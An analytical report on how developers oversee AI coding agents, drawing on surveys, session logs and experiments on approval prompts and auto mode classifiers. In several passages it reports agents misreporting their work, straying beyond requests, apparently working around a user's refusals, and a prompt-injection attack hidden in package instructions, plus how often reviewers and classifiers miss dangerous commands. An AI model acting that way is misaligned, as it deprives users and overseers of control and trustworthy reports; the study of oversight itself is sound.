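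To keep up, developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

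In the session studies, agents sometimes strayed from their plans, or passed every test and still made a mistake. A developer who relied on either of the first two shortcuts could therefore miss such an error, even if she had planned the task carefully.

### How little people watch

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored the agent during a run. Most never looked for its reasoning, and those who read it or the action log did so quickly. They usually became suspicious because of indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or an unusual number of turns in the conversation. One developer had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, agents began doing things he hadn't asked for.

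A developer can notice these signs without opening any record, but they only help with problems that build up over time. An agent can delete the wrong folder in its second command, when the run and the conversation are still short.

Developers also had little to gain from catching a problem early if they couldn't fix it while the agent was running. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

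Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants monitored so little because they delegated small tasks. One participant described runs of a few dozen seconds to a minute, which leave almost nothing to watch. If that is the reason, the finding may not hold for the longer runs that became common in 2026.

However, a later observational study found a similar pattern. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. Each participant then drew a diagram of how they supervised the work. Many separated monitoring from waiting, when the agent runs and the developer's attention is elsewhere. One developer used the waiting time to plan the next task for another agent, and one said he did other work or watched YouTube. A third alternated between reading the agent's output and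 leaving it to run, and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong when he returned.

These developers were sharing their screens and thinking aloud for an audience, which should have encouraged them to watch the agent. If they waited even then, they probably wait more when alone. Those who supervise a second agent while they wait are also in the situation where Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency.

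The surveys suggest much more monitoring, but the relevant answers don't specify how often developers checked on the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Someone who glances at the terminal twice an hour and once stopped a runaway agent could honestly choose the first answer. In the earlier of the two surveys, 40.2 per cent also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

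In that survey, 26.2 per cent of respondents said they watched which files the agent read, which is relevant to the dispute about hidden file names in Claude Code. The respondents used various products, so this isn't an estimate for Claude Code users, but it suggests that the developers who objected weren't a tiny minority.

### What people think they understand

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.0 per cent of the 115 survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3 per cent claimed partial understanding, and 0.9 per cent claimed none. Yet 62.6 per cent of the same respondents had doubts about whether agents were really taking the actions they reported. At least 41 people must therefore have claimed full understanding and also had doubts.

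Those two answers can be consistent. A developer may know exactly what `npm test` does and still doubt the agent's statement that it ran the command. That doubt is well founded, since Yang and colleagues often found unfaithful claims in work reports. Developers' confidence in their own understanding is harder to assess because nobody tested it. A respondent might have claimed full understanding without knowing that her approval of a test command would remain in effect after the session ended.

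The interviewees were less confident than the survey respondents, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One could follow the agent's output but not what happened "under the hood". Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but was still unsure what the agent in his editor was doing. The two groups may have differed, but the format may also have mattered, because explaining something for half an hour can reveal gaps in understanding that picking a survey option would not.

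Most people said they built their understanding by checking the agent's work during or after a task. In the survey, 73.9 per cent reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0 per cent looked at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. But 42.1 per cent of those who answered the later questions on permissions and oversight sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

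Approval prompts were also a source of information. One interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. Another said he couldn't really see what subagents were doing or what instructions they had.

### How people read approval prompts

Before asking about permissions, the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* checked whether respondents had noticed agents asking for them. Eight of the 115 hadn't. They may have used a mode that seldom asks, or clicked through requests without registering them. The other 107 answered questions about how they handled requests, and could choose more than one answer:

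| What respondents said they did | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, over 20 points more than the share who said they read requests carefully. Some people may attend to permissions mainly through their settings, but the difference also shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question.

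Most people said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6 per cent) and at unexpected requests (63.6 per cent). But a third said they had become less careful over time, as research on habituation would predict. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

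Of the 107 respondents, 61.7 per cent would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56.1 per cent would never grant it administrator rights. Almost all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to approve read-only requests.

The preference for read-only requests can conflict with the wish to protect sensitive data. A user who considers reading harmless and writing dangerous would approve a command that searches their home directory for a word, because it changes nothing. But the output may include a stored password, which would then enter the agent's context. Claude Code's default sandbox settings wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

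### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Reviewing code and approving an action are different tasks. A developer can review code after the agent has finished, comparing versions at her own pace. To judge a command, she has to predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may not show up in the code. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people who reviewed code carefully were also careful about approving actions.

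Respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, accessing the internet and reading secret files. Of the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type without close review. So did 65 (67 per cent) of the other 97.

The difference was not statistically significant ($p = .383$). Wu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning careful code reviewers had somewhat lower odds of approving actions without a close look, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42. Careful reviewers could therefore have less than half the odds of the others, or higher odds, so the survey doesn't establish that the groups behave alike. Most of the careful code reviewers surveyed did admit to approving some actions this way.

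"At least one type" is also a low threshold, since it would include someone who approves web requests without close review but studies every deletion. For individual types, the share who often skipped close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for accessing the internet and other outside services. Even 21 per cent is a lot, considering how many respondents in the other survey said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

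Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the action types, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether inspecting diffs makes people more careful or whether careful people are more inclined to inspect diffs.

Wu and colleagues found that respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check the actions that still needed approval less closely. To test whether people compensate for greater autonomy with closer checks, they compared autonomy in each of 11 development activities with approval habits for each of seven action types. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with more approvals without close review. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also did not report more safeguards.

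How much autonomy developers gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1 per cent. The rest includes measurement error and individual preferences about particular activities. Two colleagues on the same project may therefore differ greatly in how freely they let an agent change the same security code.

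Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the 46 who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds of often approving actions without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the aware group (interval 1.32 to 5.78).

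The survey doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Someone who approves freely has more chances to see something go wrong, so the habit may have come before the knowledge. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who know the risks may also shift their attention from approving each action to watching the agent work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the comparison group was small.

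The question about approvals is also a weak measure, particularly for coding agents. Products differ in which actions need approval, and users can approve some commands in advance, but the survey had no question about these allow rules. It covered the past month, when many Claude Code users moved to auto mode. Some respondents may have been describing prompts they dismissed, and others actions for which they never saw a prompt.

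Only 41 of the 203 respondents (20 per cent) said they logged or audited agent actions. Far more probably had logs, since 79 per cent used Claude Code, which saves a transcript of each session by default. The 20 per cent therefore seems to count people who deliberately keep or consult a record, which suggests that most transcripts go unread.

### When people's answers and behaviour differ

None of these surveys compared people's answers with their settings or session logs. An eye-tracking experiment shows that such answers can be misleading even when people try to be accurate. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked where 32 software practitioners looked as they reviewed four Python files. Labels attributed some passages to a language model, but people had written all the code, and each passage carried the label for only some participants.

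Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did spend longer on it, about 15 seconds (60 per cent) more for one 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped the same distance from one point to the next with and without the label. Shorter jumps indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that the participants had taken more time without being more thorough.

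That conclusion depends on treating eye movements as a measure of thoroughness, and participants may have spent some of the extra time thinking. Still, their own descriptions wouldn't have shown the difference. Similarly, a developer who says she reads approval prompts carefully may mean only that she pauses over them.

Older security studies found that people described themselves as more careful than they were. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 people working in IT said that the time since a website's security certificate had expired affected their trust in it, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate. *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) reports that almost 40 per cent of those who said they would never enter personal data on a pop-up page entered it on a fake spam site during a test.

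If developers describe themselves too favourably in the same way, fewer than 47.7 per cent read approval prompts carefully, and more than a third have become less careful over time. Admissions of carelessness are easier to believe than claims of care, because respondents have less reason to invent them. Neither kind of answer measures how often a careless approval let something harmful through.

Neither survey drew a random sample, so the percentages also describe only the people who chose to answer. Someone who follows a LinkedIn or Reddit link to a survey about coding agents is probably more interested in them than the average user, and may have stronger opinions about permissions. People who had given up on agents weren't eligible for Wu and colleagues' survey. The 61 per cent found among these careful reviewers therefore may not hold for careful reviewers in general, and recruiting a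 larger sample in the same way wouldn't solve the problem.

Paying survey participants attracts bots and people who aren't developers. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They rejected 251 mainly for being completed too quickly, and others for duplicate answers or failed attention checks. One rejected submission had an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The strict screening may also have removed some real developers who were simply fast. The main results pointed in the same direction among LinkedIn and Prolific respondents, which makes it less likely that one bad source produced them.

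### A refusal that may not have held

Interviews can reveal problems that a survey designer wouldn't think to ask about. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. He refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. He felt that it had found a way around his refusals, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

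The lack of a prompt may have had an ordinary explanation. If Codex was using its `on-request` policy and the agent found a method that stayed inside the sandbox, it didn't need to ask for permission. Agents also commonly try another method after a refusal, and users often want them to. But even if the permission rules worked perfectly, the participant couldn't tell from the screen whether the agent had used a permitted alternative or bypassed the rules.

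A refusal is also ambiguous. A developer who refuses an agent's request to read a file of passwords may object to that command, or to any attempt to get the passwords. The harness records that she refused one action, and the agent may then look for the same password in an environment variable (a setting that running programs can read). *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Until they do, she has to state the wider restriction in words or set technical limits for each route she can think of.

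Approvals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, so he couldn't have predicted this from a list of the rules in force. He would have needed to know how the agent had interpreted the task.

### What people want to see and control

When asked what they would change, 57.9 per cent of the 107 respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted audit logs or other lasting information about the agent's work, 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8 per cent wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed where the agent had been and what it had seen.

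Many coding agents already save logs, so people who ask for them may not know they exist, or may find them unusable. The same study gives some support to the second explanation, since one interviewee found the operation history hard to validate and others gave up on reasoning traces because they were too long. These users would need a log that picked out the few actions that mattered, such as a file opened outside the project, rather than a longer log.

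Only one interviewee asked for a persistent view that showed, in one place, which permissions were active and how the agent was using files and information. The survey results give no separate figure for this request, so it is unclear how many others share it. Claude Code still spreads information about permissions over several displays.

People who want this control don't necessarily want more interruptions. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent consults its user, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu and colleagues found that 65 per cent of respondents wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

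The most common reason respondents gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command, which is what approval prompts are mainly designed to catch. The prompts are less effective at catching an agent that is competently building the wrong thing, because each step looks harmless.

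Wu and colleagues also asked an open question about what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, and grouped 175 answers:

| What the agent would need to be | Share of answers | What people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 66% | It gets the work right and checks it |
| Observable | 35% | It shows what it does and why |
| Bounded | 34% | It stays within permissions and protects sensitive data |
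| Reversible | 19% | Users can limit or undo the damage from its mistakes |

An answer could fall into several groups, and 59 per cent mentioned at least one of the last three. But asking about autonomy seems to have prompted some of these concerns. Ninety people also answered a question about the one thing they would fix or add. Of these, 32 per cent mentioned limits on the agent when asked about autonomy, but only 12 per cent did when naming their one change. The limit of one change may partly explain the gap, since most people asked for better work from the agent.

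Developers think of asking for better controls when they consider leaving the agent alone, so tool makers may easily miss the request in ordinary feedback. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Deny rules and sandboxes already offer some of that control, provided the developer can tell that they are in force.

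## What usage data from real sessions show

Unlike surveys, session logs don't rely on users to remember what they approved or when they interrupted the agent. But most of these logs belong to the companies that sell the agents. The approval rates, automatic-approval figures and harm comparison below come from Anthropic, which used some of them to argue for making auto mode the default. Outsiders can't check them against the raw data. A public collection of sessions and a study by Microsoft researchers provide some independent evidence.

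### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

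Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people who turn off approval prompts are still supervising the agent. That is more encouraging than the interviews in which developers said they rarely watched a run.

Experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often as less experienced ones, but still in only about 9 turns in 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on the study, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, so many turns probably ended before anyone had a reason to stop them.

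People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. A higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users are watching for dangerous commands.

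### Other explanations for the pattern

Experienced users may interrupt more turns simply because their turns contain more actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. Suppose every user has the same probability $p$ of stopping the agent at each action. The share of turns they interrupt, if each turn would otherwise have $n$ actions, is then

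$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If novices interrupt 5 per cent of their five-action turns, the chance of an interruption at each action, $p$, is about 1 per cent. With the same $p$, users would interrupt nearly 12 per cent of 12-action turns, which is more than the 9 per cent Anthropic observed, even though everyone in this example watches equally closely.

The calculation is rough because expertise differs from experience with the product. Anthropic rated expertise separately for each task, so someone with 750 sessions could still count as a novice. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, it found only 9 per cent more actions for each step on a five-point scale from novice to expert. On that estimate, a five-action turn would grow to about seven actions, and interruptions would rise from 5 to 7 per cent. Longer turns could therefore explain about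 half of the observed increase or all of it, depending on the estimate.

The most experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and less enthusiastic users may have dropped out early. Researchers would need to compare the same people's early and late sessions to separate changes in users' habits from changes in who remained.

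Timing could also matter, because users could reach 750 sessions only late in the period, when they may have had better models and more reason to trust them. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users may see prompts mainly because prompting was the default setting.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, found that better-performing agents drew far fewer corrections. The simulated user doesn't get bored or tired, so this difference can't come from declining attention. In real sessions, such as those at Anthropic, a fall in corrections could come from better agents, less attentive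 users, or both.

These explanations don't rule out the change of strategy that Anthropic describes. The interruptions make it unlikely that experienced users generally stop paying attention once they turn off the prompts. But the data don't establish that experienced users monitor the agent more closely than new users do.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in its account of building auto mode that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97 per cent and argued that such a high rate suggested many users were approving by reflex.

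As with browser warnings, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Suppose one prompt in 500 asks to run a dangerous command. A perfect reviewer refuses that command and approves the other 499, for an approval rate of 99.8 per cent. Real users also refuse harmless commands, perhaps because they want the agent to try a different method. The table compares four possible reviewers:

| Reviewer | Harmless commands refused | Dangerous command | Approval rate |
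|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 499 | Refused | 99.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 499 | Approved | 100% |
| Often wants another method, and notices the danger | 15 of 499 | Refused | 96.8% |
| Often wants another method, but misses the danger | 15 of 499 | Approved | 97.0% |

The last two reviewers make opposite decisions about the dangerous command, but their approval rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. An approval rate of 97 per cent would prove that users had missed dangerous commands only if such commands made up more than 3 per cent of prompts.

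Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of tool calls on its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, appeared irreversible. Some of those would be actions the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer, so unwanted irreversible actions are probably rarer. But the estimate covers many kinds of agents, and a coding agent's prompts may contain a different mix of actions.

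The rise from 93 to 97 per cent means the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have requested fewer bad commands. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period it covers, so the two figures may not be comparable.

People refuse plans much more often than commands. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains many choices that a user may want to change, while a command such as `npm test` contains few. The test that Anthropic commissioned, with 1,053 people, measured attention to commands more directly.

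### Sessions that show few prompts or none

The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions mode. The figure covers only the starting mode, which users can change during a session.

Many other users had saved rules that removed a large share of their prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active terminal users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as `python`. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can start other programs. A user with such a rule could see "manual mode on" while the agent ran, without asking her, almost any code it wrote.

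Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different decisions. It would include the developer in the running example, who saved an approval for `npm test`, as well as someone who turned off nearly every check.

In describing auto mode's design, Anthropic conceded that the mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. The later figures suggest that many users weren't doing this, but they don't show how many were.

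### Harm under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm:

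- 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 meant serious harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database.
- 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

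These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't mean that 6.3 per cent of all manual sessions caused serious harm. The comparison could reverse if the safety systems flagged the two groups at different rates. Suppose they flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions. For every 100,000 sessions of each kind, there would be 1,000 flagged manual sessions, 63 with serious harm, and 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions, 72 with serious harm. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, the number of sessions or a margin of error.

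Auto mode was still optional, so users were not assigned to a mode at random and the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic had warned that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed this advice would have used manual approval for work where a mistake could reach severity 7, making manual approval look worse than it was. Auto mode users may also have run longer sessions with more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it was.

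The manual group may also have included harmful actions that no person reviewed, because broad saved allow rules, such as those for `python`, apply in Manual mode but not in auto mode. Some of the gap may therefore come from these rules rather than from people making worse decisions than the classifier. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would need to report how many of the harmful actions had appeared in a permission prompt.

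The comparison still usefully describes how people used the product, including their saved rules. It doesn't support the idea that Manual mode alone made sessions safe. But it can't show how much a particular user would reduce her risk by switching to auto mode.

### Corrections in public sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the public collection of sessions used in several studies of agents' work reports. By September 2026, the collection contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers recorded their sessions with a tool from the company Entire.

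In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Far more often, they let the agent finish, and after 45.7 per cent of turns they used their next message to correct it, reject its work or report a failure. In total, users interrupted or objected to 50.2 per cent of turns, and the rates stayed fairly stable between January and September.

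One user asked for changes to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing it was still broken. The second user could have caught the error without following any of the agent's steps.

Users objected most often, at a rate of 74 per cent, in a group of prompts about user interfaces and a group about debugging version-control data. However, most of the version-control prompts came from Entire's own repository. Users may have objected so often to interface work because they could easily see the result, but such work also involves matters of taste, which may be the reason instead.

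Users can demand many changes to an agent's work and still miss security weaknesses in its code. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code as when they shared the writing. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work. However, a third of all the new weaknesses involved a single rule about GitHub workflow files, and the projects may have differed.

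Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to identify the objections. Its labels for whether a message was an objection matched human labels in 79 of 100 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below 46 per cent. They also counted messages in which users changed their minds, for example by deciding to skip the tests, and these don't show that anyone found an error.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. It may exclude some of the worst sessions, those in which the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely. About 16 per cent of sessions came from Entire's own repository. People who install a tool to record their agents may supervise them more closely than most users do.

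Findings also differ on how often the agent asks for help. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. The measures may differ, because SWE-chat seems to count uses of a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic had Claude identify the agent's reasons for stopping, which would produce a higher rate if it included questions at the end of ordinary replies. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions, it is safer for users not to assume that the agent will ask whenever it is unsure.

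### Watching developers work on real issues

Logs don't show where the user was looking. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) recorded 19 Microsoft developers as they worked on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and sent it 269 prompts while thinking aloud. Most had never used a coding agent.

Participants followed the agent's work live for 84 per cent of their prompts, much more than the later interviews suggest. They were beginners, with a researcher watching and only about an hour to work, so this is probably close to the upper end of what developers do. They reviewed the edited lines after 67 per cent of the responses in which the agent changed code, but rejected changes only 10 per cent of the time, usually preferring to ask for improvements. They rarely rejected changes despite reviewing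 them often, which is another reason not to treat high approval rates as proof of carelessness.

The developers stopped the agent early in 11 per cent of prompts. They stopped 39 per cent of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9 per cent of shorter ones. The overall rate implies that fewer than 20 responses had more than three actions, so the 39 per cent figure is imprecise. But it fits the explanation that people interrupt longer turns more often, whatever their experience with the product.

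Sometimes a developer noticed a problem but did nothing that the agent's log would record as intervention, so the log would look the same as if the developer had been away. One developer knew from experience with the project that a slow test command meant the tests were failing, and worked on the problem by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. Another thought the agent was no longer doing anything useful but let it finish, fearing that stopping it would break something.

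An interruption is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the user was thinking. Someone who stops a slow command may not know that it was also about to overwrite a database. Kumar and colleagues could learn more than a log contains because their participants explained themselves aloud, but they didn't test whether participants knew which actions the agent could take without asking. Neither Anthropic's usage data nor SWE-chat includes such a test, and a user can approve, interrupt and correct an agent while being wrong about which permission mode is on.

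## Controlled experiments on approval and review

Researchers running an experiment can plant a request they know to be bad and count how many participants refuse it, which they can't do with session logs. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned the largest such test of a coding agent.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

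Just 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
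| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers mostly failed to catch the commands that auto mode's classifier missed. They refused about 5 per cent of the commands it allowed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, not 6. The commands that were hard for the classifier to catch therefore seem to have been hard for people too. A company that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

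Some products, such as Copilot with assisted permissions, send doubtful actions to the user. If auto mode had sent its 937 blocked commands to these testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, 800 would have run (the lower left cell). People might review prompts more carefully if they appeared only for actions a model had flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers also refused a smaller share of clearly dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of all permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, so testers late in a session refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

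Habituation would predict the decline, but it explains only part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or never meant to read the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers saw it late. If hasty testers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, some of the decline would come from the changing mix of testers rather than habituation.

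### How far the result carries

Anthropic designed and paid for the comparison, and published it in the announcement of the default it was defending. The announcement gives totals but not the commands, the testers' instructions or the results for each session. The most important missing detail is the number of different commands. If the study used only ten, the classifier was in effect tested on ten cases, and its 89 per cent is much less precise than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

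It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The announcement calls them "professional testers", while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". A professional app tester may not recognise a destructive shell command that would make an experienced programmer stop.

The testers lost nothing if a command deleted files in their borrowed test environment, and they may reasonably have thought that approving was the quickest way to finish a paid task. Some of the 910 approvals could therefore come from people who understood the command and didn't care. A developer with her own unsaved work on the machine would have more reason to refuse. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The net effect is unknown, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their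 own projects.

The planted commands were also all obviously dangerous and unrelated to the agent's work, which makes them easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. Agents that cause damage in real sessions often reach the harmful action through a series of plausible steps. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases, the classifier missed 17 per cent. It missed about 81 per cent in an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

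Some harmful commands look like routine ones. The programmer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's argument that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but described an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In his example, the agent follows a software package's instructions to download model files before running the tests, and the download program also steals the user's data. Neither a tester nor a classifier could see the danger in the command's text.

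Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about such hidden instructions. Anthropic had commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with no permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, leaving little for the classifier to block. The test also had no human reviewers, so it can't support Anthropic's statement that auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure".

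The published results also don't show how often the testers refused harmless commands. A reviewer who refused everything would catch all 1,053 dangerous commands but also block all legitimate work. Auto mode wrongly blocked few ordinary calls in Anthropic's earlier tests, so overblocking is unlikely to explain its lead over the testers, but a full comparison would score the testers and auto mode on both harmless and dangerous commands.

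Even with generous allowances for low stakes and inexperience, the result suggests that a prompt before each command is not a reliable safeguard. Real developers who rejected dangerous commands four times as often as these testers would still approve almost half of them.

### Rules that send the decision back

People might make better decisions about an agent's permissions before a task than in the middle of it. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 pass to the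 airport lounge.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Each person in the third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

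| Scheme | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

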